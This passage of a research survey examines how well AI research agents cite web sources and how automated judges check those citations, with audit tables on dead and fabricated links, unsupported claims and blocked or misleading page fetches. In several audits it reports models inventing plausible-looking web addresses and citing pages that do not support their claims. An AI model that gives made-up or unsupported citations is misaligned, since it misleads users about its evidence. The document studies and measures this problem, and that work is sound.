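In about 70% of their harmful reversals, the Claude models found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. In one search task, an answer named the Wikipedia cast page for a *Captain America* film and gave it a footnote number, but did not show its URL. Sonnet accepted the footnote as a reference to the page in all three runs without a hint, but in all three runs with the note, it looked at the same footnote and failed the answer for lacking a link.

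A one-line instruction to distrust any earlier verdict reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals across the five sets from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced corrections of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. A judge that receives only a claim and a page has no earlier verdict to follow, so the simplest protection is to leave earlier verdicts out of its instructions. However, the Verifier in *Mind2Web 2* also receives the agent's complete answer, where the agent can claim to have confirmed everything.

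About a third of the corrections came from better checking. In one of these cases, an agent had said that the film *Fanny and Alexander* was on a list of favourites that the director Ari Aster chose for Criterion, a film distributor, but Criterion's site blocked the judge from opening the page. Without a hint, Sonnet did not find the list in about 20 searches. It passed the answer in two of three runs, on the grounds that the address looked like the others and the film was a well-known Criterion title.

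With a note saying that the work was incomplete, Sonnet began in the same way and met the same block, but then requested a copy of the page from the Wayback Machine. The archived list did not include *Fanny and Alexander*, and Sonnet rejected the answer in all three runs. In the runs that Brown and colleagues compared in detail, Sonnet made 40 tool calls both with and without the note, so the extra success did not come from working longer.

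The note happened to be right, but it contained no evidence about the film. The archived page settled the question, and a judge restricted to the links in the answer could not have opened it. Under the rules of *Mind2Web 2*, such a judge would have rejected the claim whether or not the film was on the list.

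## Audits of deployed systems

Several teams have run checkers like these on models and products that people already use. Some audits check only whether the cited page exists, while others also check whether it supports the claim. Unsupported claims are much more common than missing pages.

### Links that do not open

Rao and colleagues checked links from two sets of answers. The first set contains reports that ten systems wrote for the 100 tasks of *DeepResearch Bench*, which Du and colleagues collected in 2025. The second contains answers that three models with web search gave to questions from ExpertQA, a collection of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields.

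A program requested each link while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. A link failed if the server returned an error, the connection broke or the request timed out. Status 403, "forbidden", did not count as a failure, because many sites send it to programs they want to keep out. The program then classified a failing link as dead if the Wayback Machine held a copy and as fabricated if it did not. These are the results for the first set.

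| System | Links | Failed | Fabricated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
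| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two deep research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the two agents' links, accounts for the whole gap. OpenAI Deep Research had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search models. The audit is therefore good evidence of a problem with Google's agent in 2025, but only weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

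Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may have combined the addresses of pages it had read into plausible new ones, while OpenAI's may have been limited to citing pages it had visited. They had no access to the systems, so they could not test this.

The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links for these ten systems, but the numbers in the table add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the original collection, since an appendix uses it as a total for "all models". The percentages are unaffected because each is based on one system's own links, but together they rest on less than half as many links as the abstract implies.

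In the second set, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates also varied by subject; Claude's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. However, the researchers took these links from the parts of each provider's output that list search results and sources, so many may never have appeared as citations in an answer.

### What a missing archive copy shows

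Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as conservative lower bounds, but their method can err in both directions:

- If a real page disappears before the archive has saved it, its link counts as fabricated. This makes the rate too high.
- If an agent invents an address on a site that answers every program with a 403, the link does not count as failing. This makes the rate too low.
- If a site redirects invented addresses to its home page, the link appears to work. This also makes the rate too low.

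The researchers used an automated browser to open 600 of the links that their method could not classify. They report that 89% were "not dead", but only 32% showed real content. The other 57% led to a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier, which shows that the site is running but not that the page exists. The test therefore cannot rule out invented addresses on blocked sites or show how many real pages the archive missed.

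Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real chats in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They asked users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to request their chat histories under European data protection law and donate them, and 613 people contributed 171,264 conversations. The histories record which pages the search tool returned, so the researchers could tell whether a cited link had come from a search result.

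They used the same archive rule, but only for links that returned status 404 or 410, which mean no page exists at the address. The table covers cited links that had appeared in the search results.

| Product | Cited links | Opened | Unclear | Fabricated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159,580 | 86.0% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude | 5,409 | 88.4% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Grok | 1,943 | 91.8% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
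| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 88.2% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The "fabricated" rates should be near zero, because a model that copies a link from a search result has not invented it. Most of ChatGPT's 2.0% are probably real pages that the archive never saved, although a search index can also contain faulty addresses. ChatGPT also cited 8,930 links that its search had not returned, and only 1.0% of those counted as fabricated. If the label mainly measured invention, these links should have had the higher rate.

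Of the ChatGPT links from search results that returned a 404 or 410, 55% had no archived copy, which gives a rough benchmark for the first audit. In that audit, 35% of the failing links from OpenAI Deep Research had no copy, as did about 38% of those from the two Claude models. The links without copies could all have pointed to real pages that were never archived. This explanation is less plausible for Google's deep research agent, where the share was 72%. The comparison is approximate because people's chats lead to different pages than research tasks do.

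The four GPT models with search stand out most. They had about 109 failing links in total, and the archive held no copy of any of them. If the links had pointed to real pages, the archive should have held dozens. The models most likely generated addresses that never existed, although a consistent fault in extracting the addresses from the text could produce the same pattern.

An agent may have done the research even when a judge correctly returns a "fabricated" verdict. In *Mind2Web 2*, for example, Operator found the right page but then miscopied its address. A judge that sees only the answer cannot distinguish this copying error from invention, but a judge that also sees a log of the pages the agent visited could.

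### Letting a model check its own links

To reduce these failures, Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a short program that a model can call while writing an answer. It labels each link as live, dead, likely fabricated or unknown. Unlike the main audit, it checks the archive only after a 404 and labels all other errors as unknown.

The researchers gave three models the tool and 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links over several rounds and replace any that failed. The share of links confirmed as dead or fabricated fell sharply:

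- GPT-5.1: from 16.0% to 0.6%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: from 6.1% to 0.1%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: from 4.9% to 0.8%

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A table in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and another 1.8% as likely fabricated, a total of 2.4%. The table may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, but the paper does not explain the difference.

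Between 10% and 20% of the links remained "unknown". In the browser test, 11% of such links were dead. If the same share were dead here, each model's final rate would rise by one or two percentage points.

GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, benefited less. It called the tool but often proposed rejected links again, and 48 fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Its final failure rate was 7.5%.

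urlhealth checks only whether a page exists. A model could replace a dead link with a working page on the wrong subject, and the tool would report an improvement. The experiment did not measure whether the new pages supported the claims.

### Working links with unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues measured whether cited pages support the claims that cite them. They built their own research agent, ran it with 14 language models and applied three checks to each citation. A link works if the program can retrieve readable content from it, so paywalls and bot blocks count as failures. A page is relevant if a language model classifies it as being on the same topic as the claim. A citation passes the fact check if the page supports the claim's facts or is consistent with them, and fails if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain.

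| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

GPT-5.4 ranks first among these models for working links, with one failure in 2,159 checks. But fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check, which puts it near the bottom for support.

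The study describes 130 questions, but each model probably answered only 30. The share of questions on which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and no whole number out of 130 gives either figure.

Its method of pairing sentences with links may also understate how well the cited pages support the answers. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program attaches it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own. This is often what the writer intended, but if one of those sentences was common knowledge or the model's own conclusion, the cited page may not mention it, and the citation fails for that sentence.

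### More searching and less support

The same study varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, the agent could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
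| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues report an average fall of about 42%, measured in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, an average of 42.0. Relative to their initial rates, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus lost 28%, an average of 53%.

The average doesn't show how differently the two models declined. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and another third between 100 and 150. Opus declined gradually and changed little after 50 calls.

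The starting rates may also be imprecise, because an agent with only two tool calls can cite few pages. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, so 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations and 80.0% from as few as five.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up their contents. That is plausible, because links kept working and pages stayed relevant at every depth. But longer research also produces more sentences that draw on several pages. Like FACT, the fact check reads one page at a time, so it would fail such sentences even if they were well sourced. Giving the judge all the cited pages together could separate the two explanations.

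### Real pages that mislead

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined citations to pages that do exist. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects ranging from medicine to bicycle repair, and put them to ten models with web search between 26 March and 9 April 2026. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. A language model then judged three kinds of failure:

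- Fidelity: the page does not contain the claim or is only loosely related to it. This applied to 30.6% of the citations judged.
- Suitability: the type of source is inappropriate for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. This applied to 27.1%.
- Alignment: the page's purpose conflicts with the user's need, such as an advertisement cited for a factual answer. This applied to 5.1%.

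Only the first of the three failures concerns support. The check for the second uses a fixed table of subjects and source types, so a blog on a medical subject gets the lowest score even if a doctor wrote it. The three failures seem largely unrelated, because only 0.42% of citations had all three, about as many as chance would produce.

The judge placed each citation in one of five categories, and the fidelity rate is lenient in that it counts only the two worst as failures.

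| Judge's category | Share of citations | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports every claim | 61.2% | No |
| The answer leaves out an important qualification | 7.1% | No |
| The answer reverses or overstates the page | 1.1% | No |
| The page is only loosely related | 6.1% | Yes |
| The page supports none of the claims | 24.5% | Yes |

By a strict standard, 38.8% of the citations lacked full support.

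The judge was too harsh in another respect. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for its claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge gave this the lowest score, and the researchers confirmed the score after searching the page for "99.4%" and finding nothing. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which means that 99.4% survived. The page therefore supports the figure under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, which accepts an age worked out from two dates.

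In another example, Grok correctly described the layers of an image recognition network called YOLO but cited a tutorial that did not contain those details. They came from the original research paper.

### A trade-off between models

The models with the fewest fidelity failures tended to cite less suitable sources. GPT-5 had a fidelity failure rate of 42.3% and a suitability failure rate of 8.0%, compared with 12.3% and 30.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to the provider, and calculate that it explains 88% of the variation in fidelity.

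However, the study also extracted claims differently across providers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, it took the last two sentences before each citation, which can include a sentence that the link was not meant to support. For Anthropic, it used the "cited_text" field, which in Anthropic's interface holds an excerpt from the cited page, not a sentence from the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence attributed to Claude Haiku matches the cited page almost word for word. Claude's failure rate may therefore be low partly because the study compared cited pages with excerpts from those same pages.

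Comparisons within one provider avoid this problem. Perplexity's reasoning model had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, although their sources were almost equally suitable. xAI's Grok models with and without reasoning differed by only about two points, so reasoning does not always help.

In the study, 96% of answers from Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning had at least one failure of any kind. The abstract misreports this figure, the study's best known, by stating that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate, 71.3%, and also gave the fewest citations per answer. An answer with more citations has more chances to contain a bad one.

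### The citations nobody could read

The crawler in this study could read only 58.3% of the distinct links. Because the readable pages were cited slightly more often, they covered 63.2% of the citations. After the researchers removed code fragments and other unusable text, the judge scored 60% of all citations.

Of the 1.27 million original citations, 18% failed the fidelity check, 42% passed and 40% received no verdict. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, even if every verdict was right.

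Seo and colleagues call their published rates lower bounds because forums and blogs, which often score badly for suitability, were the hardest pages to read. But many of the unread citations were PDFs, often from research bodies and public institutions, which score well. The researchers acknowledge that leaving these out makes suitability look worse. For fidelity, there is no clear reason to expect unread pages to support the claims that cite them less often than readable pages do.

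The study also labels some unreachable links as "phantom" citations. They made up 2.1% to 5.0% of citations for most models, but 14.4% and 15.5% for the two Gemini models. Google's interface supplies its links as redirects, which the crawler had to follow to find the real address, so some of the Gemini failures may have occurred during the redirect.

The "phantom" label also covers real pages that have disappeared. One citation with this label pointed to the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, whose website had closed in June 2025. The citation would otherwise have received the highest suitability score.

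### Failures in whole tasks

The audits so far count individual citations, while *Mind2Web 2* shows how citation failures affect a complete task. An answer to one of its tasks can fail because of a citation error, such as an invented link, or for a reason unrelated to its sources, such as a total that is over budget.

The best of the ten systems, OpenAI Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks. Its results were 50–70% as good as those of people, and it took about half the time. It did better than people on some tasks that required close attention over a long search, where people get tired and lose track of details. Deep research systems as a group clearly outperformed Operator and ordinary models with search.

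All the systems struggled with questions about information that changes, because a search engine's stored copy of a page can be out of date. An agent that relies on the stored copy may report last month's price for a wardrobe and link to a page that now shows a different price. The judge would find that the link works but the claim is false, even though the agent accurately reported what it had read.

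These results are a record of the systems available in spring 2025, and they do not give a rate of bad citations.

### Why the rates differ

The audits define a failing link differently, and the stricter definitions do not always produce the higher rates:

- Rao and colleagues counted most errors and timeouts but not 403 responses, and found that 5–18% of links failed.
- Onweller and colleagues also counted blocks and paywalls, but found that fewer than 6% failed for the leading models.
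- Amani and colleagues counted only links whose server reported that there was no page. For links from search results, the rate was between 0.5% and 3.6%.

The age of the reports probably explains part of the difference. The first audit used reports written in 2025 and appeared in April 2026, so some pages had many months to disappear. In the second, the program checked the links in the same process that produced the reports. The systems also differed, since the second audit used newer models in an agent the researchers had built.

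Two studies of the same reports can produce results that seem to conflict. Du and colleagues found support for 94.0% of the citations in reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a later check, 7.8% of the links in those reports failed, which would leave at most 92.2% supported if every failing link had counted as unsupported from the start. Some pages may have disappeared between the two checks, or the first judge may have left out pages it could not read. The two studies also averaged their results differently, which could explain a gap this small.

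Support rates depend just as much on which claims are counted. Amani and colleagues included claims without a link and found that only 30–46% of all claims were supported by the citation immediately after them. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. A further 14–53% had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. A judge that opens only the cited links would count those claims as unsupported.

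How an audit treats one website can also change its result considerably. In the ExpertQA audit, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues counted all of these links as working because the ones they opened individually worked. This gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Excluding the Reddit links would raise the rate to 10.4%, and counting them all as failures would raise it to 26.7%.

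## What a judge receives when it fetches a cited page

When a judge requests a cited page, status 200 shows only that the server sent something, which may not be the page the agent cited. Suppose a judge requests the wardrobe's product page and receives status 200 with a menu and the word "Loading". If the judge treats this as the product page, it will find no price and reject the agent's claim that the wardrobe costs $249.

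### Pages that arrive without their content

A paywalled page usually shows a headline and a few opening paragraphs, or the abstract of a scientific paper, followed by a prompt to subscribe. A bot check returns a short page with a test, such as a picture puzzle, to distinguish people from programs. A consent wall covers the article with a privacy notice until the visitor responds to it. The server can send all three with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request.

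Many sites first send only a frame of menus, and scripts in the visitor's browser then fetch the main text. A program that does not run scripts receives only this frame, or shell. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a crawler received "Sorry, this webpage requires JavaScript to function correctly" for a question about ordering a birthday cake. For a question about the US Federal Communications Commission, it received a notice that two government sites had limited access because of "aggressive automated scraping".

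A "soft 404" is a missing page that the server reports as a success. A shop that no longer sells a product may redirect visitors to its home page or show "product not found" with status 200.

### How often status 200 is misleading

Zhang measured these failures with 10,307 fetches between 19 and 21 October 2026. Of these, 7,293 were for pages, including 4,795 sources cited in ExpertQA. The rest were for two invented addresses on each of 1,507 sites, which showed how each site responds when no page exists.

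Two programs fetched every page. The plain client downloaded the page without running its scripts. The rendered client opened it in the Chromium browser, gave it up to eight seconds to finish loading, and saved the visible text. Both identified themselves as desktop Chrome and, with one minor exception, obeyed each site's robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may read its pages.

A language model sorted the plain client's 4,560 successful responses into seven types. These include 172 responses to invented addresses.

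| Type | What the judge receives | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The article, product, listing or other main text | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus or an empty frame | 354 |
| Error or substitute | A "not found" message or a different page | 341 |
| Challenge | A bot check | 159 |
| Block | A notice refusing access | 83 |
| Parked | A placeholder for an unused web address | 27 |
| Consent wall | Only a cookie or privacy notice | 21 |

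A response of the first type can still be incomplete, so Zhang compared it with the rendered page. Let *a* be the share of the rendered page's sentences that the plain text contains, and *b* the share of its numerical facts. When a page has both, its retention is

*r* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

If both clients received content but *r* was below 0.5, Zhang counted the plain response as unusable.

This measure describes the whole page, so a usable response can still lack the fact the judge needs. If the plain text of a product page keeps eight of the page's ten sentences and one of its four numbers, *r* is (0.8 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525, and the page counts as usable even if the price is among the missing numbers. Most pages lost very little, with a median retention of 0.985, but 17.3% lost more than a tenth of their sentences and facts.

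Only 60.2% of the pages returned status 200. Of those responses, 20.9% were unusable, though this share varied widely with the source of the pages. The last column of the table combines the two rates into the share of all pages the plain client could read.

| Source of the pages | Returned 200 | Unusable among those | Readable overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that sites recommend to AI programs | 90.6% | 9.8% | 82% |
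| Sites that offer a plain-text version | 91.4% | 17.1% | 76% |
| Top 10,000 sites | 69.4% | 26.3% | 51% |
| Sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000 | 66.1% | 20.9% | 52% |
| Sites ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 71.1% | 16.4% | 59% |
| Sources cited in ExpertQA | 52.1% | 23.2% | 40% |

The cited sources were the hardest to read. Their servers refused 25.7% of requests with codes 401, 403 or 429, compared with 21.5% for all pages. Of their successful responses, 8.2% were bot checks or block notices, and Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer accounted for two-thirds of these. MDPI and BioMed Central publish open-access journals, so a person could have read many of those papers for free.

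The 20.9% figure may be somewhat too high. An AI assistant reviewed 300 responses from a held-out part of the data without seeing the automatic labels. Its labels implied that 20.0% of successful page fetches in that part were unusable, compared with 25.5% under the automatic labels. The same correction would lower the 20.9% to about 16%. But the 20.0% estimate comes from a small sample, with a 95% interval of 13.3% to 27.7%, and the reviewer was a language model. A person who labelled 60 of the pages agreed with the assistant on 47 of the 57 that could be decided, and accepted its labels for the other ten after discussing them with it.

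Soft 404s were also common, with 13.1% of the sites that answered the test request for an invented address returning status 200. The language model classed 28 of the 172 responses as ordinary content, because a home page looks the same whether or not the visitor asked for it. A judge has to compare the page with the address it requested to recognize this failure.

### Changes that never happened

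Zhang then tested how such responses would affect a check of old citations, using 6,156 pairs of claims and sources from ExpertQA. An expert had judged that each source fully or partly supported its claim, and the dataset had kept the relevant passage from 2023. The plain client requested the live pages again, with these results.

| Result of the fetch | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Dead link | 11.0% |
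| Refusal, other error, no response or excluded by robots.txt | 36.4% |
| Status 200, unusable | 12.2% |
| Status 200, usable | 40.5% |

By status code alone, 52.6% of the pairs look checkable, but the judge could read the page for only 40.5%.

The next step was to look for content drift, a change in a page after someone cited it that may leave the claim unsupported. A language model checked whether the 2023 passage supported the claim and, if so, whether the live page still did. To keep the text short, the model read only the 4,000-character section of the live page that best matched the claim and passage.

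Counting every response with status 200 as the real page made 274 of 1,254 claims (21.9%) seem to have lost their support. But for 217 of those 274 claims, nearly four-fifths, the fetch had failed to return a usable page. Of these responses, 96 were error, substitute or parked pages, 73 were blocks or bot checks, and 48 were shells or partial pages. With all unusable responses removed, 57 of the remaining 981 claims (5.8%) had lost their support.

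A judge that cannot recognize a failed fetch would wrongly count most of the affected claims against the agent. Of the 273 claims whose pages were unusable, the model found no support for 217, although the earlier passage had supported all of them.

The 5.8% rate covers only pages that the judge could read. For 273 of the 1,254 claims, the response was unusable, and the page may or may not have stopped supporting the claim. The true rate for all 1,254 claims could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% (57/1,254), if none of those pages had lost their support, to 26.3% (330/1,254), if all had. This range leaves out the 47.4% of pairs whose links were dead or failed openly. The readable pages are also not a random sample, because sites that have reorganized their pages or tightened their access rules may also have revised their text more than others.

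Some of the 57 remaining cases may be mistakes by the language model, for example where the supporting sentence was outside the section the model read. Zhang notes that such mistakes could also explain part of the difference between the two drift rates.

### Detecting a failed fetch

A judge can avoid many of these errors by checking whether a response is usable before assessing whether it supports the claim. Zhang tested several such checks on 99 unusable and 195 usable responses.

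| Check | Unusable responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Status code alone | 0% | 0% |
| Block detector from the crawling toolkit crawl4ai | 25% | 2% |
| Language model asked to name the type | 57% | 6% |
| Minimum text length | 76% | 7% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 82% | 13% |
| Three simple checks combined | 86% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 91% | 13% |

The combined check flags a response if any of these is true:

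- A link to a specific page redirects to the site's home page.
- The page closely resembles what the site returns for an invented address.
- The visible text has fewer than 930 characters.

For the second test, let *A* and *B* be the sets of three-word sequences in the two pages. The check flags the page if |*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*| is at least 0.3, which means at least 30% of the distinct sequences across the two pages occur in both.

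The combined check takes very little compute, and it did much better than the untrained language model, Qwen3-32B, which mistook most shells for real content. But 31 of the 99 unusable responses came from invented addresses, which the second test is designed to catch. The combined check caught 79% of the unusable responses from real pages. It caught the same share on the ExpertQA sources, with 9% false alarms, although that sample had only 57 pages and Zhang had not requested invented addresses on those sites. Most of its misses were shells with enough menu or legal text to pass the length test.

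### Opening only the doubtful pages in a browser

A judge could instead open every page in a browser, but the rendered client took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the plain client. Zhang therefore simulated a judge that uses the browser only when the combined check flags a response. The simulation covered 920 pages for which the plain client had received status 200.

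| Method | Usable content | Unusable plain response kept | Opened in a browser | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain client only | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 s |
| Browser for every page | 80.3% | 0% | 100% | 20.6 s |
| Browser for flagged pages | 81.4% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 5.8 s |

Opening only the flagged pages in the automated browser recovered slightly more content than opening every page in it, and took less than a third of the time. It recovered more because some pages are readable only with the plain client, for example when a site blocks the automated browser or a consent notice covers the text.

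The zero in the second row means only that the judge never relied on the plain response. Even in the browser, 19.7% of the pages had no usable content. With selective rendering, the judge opened another 10.8% of pages in the browser but got no usable content. The judge should therefore run the same checks on the browser's result and return "unverifiable" if they fail again.

Rendering pages in an automated browser recovered the main content for 75% of shells. Of the pages that had refused outright, 43.5% returned status 200 when rendered, although some of those responses were bot checks or shells. When Zhang compared 47 rendered pages with the same pages in an ordinary desktop browser, the automated browser had missed main content on three. The automated browser also doesn't log in, solve picture puzzles or open collapsed sections. These limits caused four of the judge's seven known errors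 in the *Mind2Web 2* agreement study.

Judges that use an AI company's own fetching tool may not get a rendered page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, hid codes in test pages and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. All three found the codes in ordinary page text, but none found the codes that a script had to display. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation confirms that its tool does not support pages that need scripts to display their content.

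The tools missed other content too. OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but would not read them, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. If the evidence lies past that point, a judge using xAI's tool would reject a good citation without any sign that text was missing.

Retrying a failed fetch may not help either. Chen, Canini and colleagues served an error, then repaired the page and asked about it again. Anthropic's tool kept returning the error throughout the test, for up to about 11 hours, without contacting the site. OpenAI's tool sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and even after that, its answers often repeated the old error. A developer who wants to be sure the page is fetched again should use a different fetching program.

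### Paywalls and partial evidence

Zhang's seven types do not include paywalls. If a newspaper sends both clients the same three opening paragraphs, the response can count as content with a retention of 1, because the comparison page is cut off too. The 20.9% rate may therefore leave out many paywalled pages, and the length test will miss any preview longer than 930 characters.

Such previews are difficult for a judge because they may contain only part of the evidence. Suppose an agent cites a medical paper for the claim that a drug reduced hospital admissions by 23%, mainly among patients over 65. The free abstract gives the 23% but not the ages. A judge that treats the abstract as the whole paper will reject the claim, although a table in the full text may support it. The accurate verdict is "supported" for the 23% reduction and "unverifiable" for the age detail.

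Reading only the abstract can also make a judge too lenient. If the abstract reports a benefit and the full paper adds that it disappeared after a year, the judge could accept a claim that the benefit lasts. Recording whether the judge read the full text or a preview would at least show which verdicts might be wrong for this reason.

The agent may have had access that the judge lacks. Deck and Tameez report in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (2026) that Dow Jones has disallowed all bots by default on its consumer news sites since May 2026. The *Journal* exempts more than 60 programs, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. A judge built by a university team is unlikely to be exempt.

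An agent can also get a page from a search index. Google's *URL context* documentation says that its tool first looks for a page in Google's web index and contacts the site only if the page is not there. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), 12 of 18 chatbots kept returning content from test websites both after the sites went offline and after robots.txt had excluded all bots. The chatbots may have used copies indexed earlier. An agent could therefore accurately report a page that a judge cannot retrieve an hour later.

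The judge cannot tell from the answer alone whether the agent read the full article or guessed its contents from a headline. A copy of what the agent read would show which it did. For scientific papers, a freely available copy may also help. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the full text in the user's own files, then in several open-access databases, and finally through Google Scholar. It also checks that the title matches the reference. This legally avoids many paywalls, but a free early draft may differ from the published paper.

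### Sites that refuse AI programs

A site can restrict AI programs by asking them to stay away in its robots.txt file, which they can ignore, or by refusing their requests. Refusal is more common among popular sites than you would expect from their robots.txt files.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) and AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) counted robots.txt rules. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent actual requests. The table shows their results for two OpenAI programs: GPTBot, which collects training data, and ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a user asks a question.

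| Date and sites | Measure | GPTBot | ChatGPT-User |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025, top million | Excluded by robots.txt | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| November 2026, top 10,000 | Excluded by robots.txt | 16.8% | 9.8% or less |
| October 2026, top 10,000 | Request refused | 26.2% | 21.2% |

The first two rows cover different sets of sites, so they do not show how fast blocking has grown. The trend is clearer for news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites excluding at least one AI program rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

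AnswerIndex first published a higher figure for GPTBot, 25.2%, because it had counted 715 sites as excluding every AI program when they had only refused access to their robots.txt file. It corrected this four days later and now lists those sites separately. Judges make a similar error when they count a claim as unsupported because they couldn't read the cited page.

Chen, Chen and Karray also measured how often sites refuse a program because of its declared name. They sent requests that differed only in that name and counted refusals by sites that accepted the request under the name Chrome.

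| Declared name | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| python-requests, a common programming tool | 23.1% |

A simple judge written in Python may send the name python-requests with each request unless its developer changes it, and more than a fifth of these sites would then refuse it. Checking robots.txt first would give little warning, because 88% of the refusals of AI programs that fetch pages at a user's request came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them.

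The judge can regain much of this access by identifying itself as Chrome, as Zhang's two programs did. This hides from the site that the visitor is a program. About a tenth of the sites that accepted a full browser still refused a simpler program that identified itself as Chrome. Chen, Chen and Karray argue instead for signed requests, which would let any program prove its identity.

Whether a fetcher can prove its identity greatly affects which pages it receives. The researchers asked Anthropic's real fetching tool to open 180 pages that had refused their own program when it used the name Claude-User. The real tool, which sites can identify because it connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of them. An agent built on that tool could therefore read and cite many pages that an independent judge cannot open, even if both give the same name.

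Some sites send AI programs different text instead of refusing them, so a judge may read something the user will not see. ChatGPT-User received an altered page from 4.6% of sites and the unknown bot from 2.9%, so most of this treatment was not specific to AI. One major news publisher served every AI program a version containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not serve to people or Google's search crawler.

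### How unequal access distorts comparisons

Two agents with equally good citations can get different scores because they cite different kinds of site. The next table uses the rates at which sites in the top 10,000 refused AI programs acting on a user's request. It assumes that an agent cites only one kind of site, that 90% of its citations are supported, and that the judge is refused at these rates and counts unreadable pages as unsupported.

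| Kind of site cited | Refusal rate | Score of an agent with 90% good citations |
|---|---|---|
| Software and documentation | 11.5% | 79.7% |
| News | 21.7% | 70.5% |
| Government | 26.3% | 66.3% |
| Online shops | 29.3% | 63.6% |
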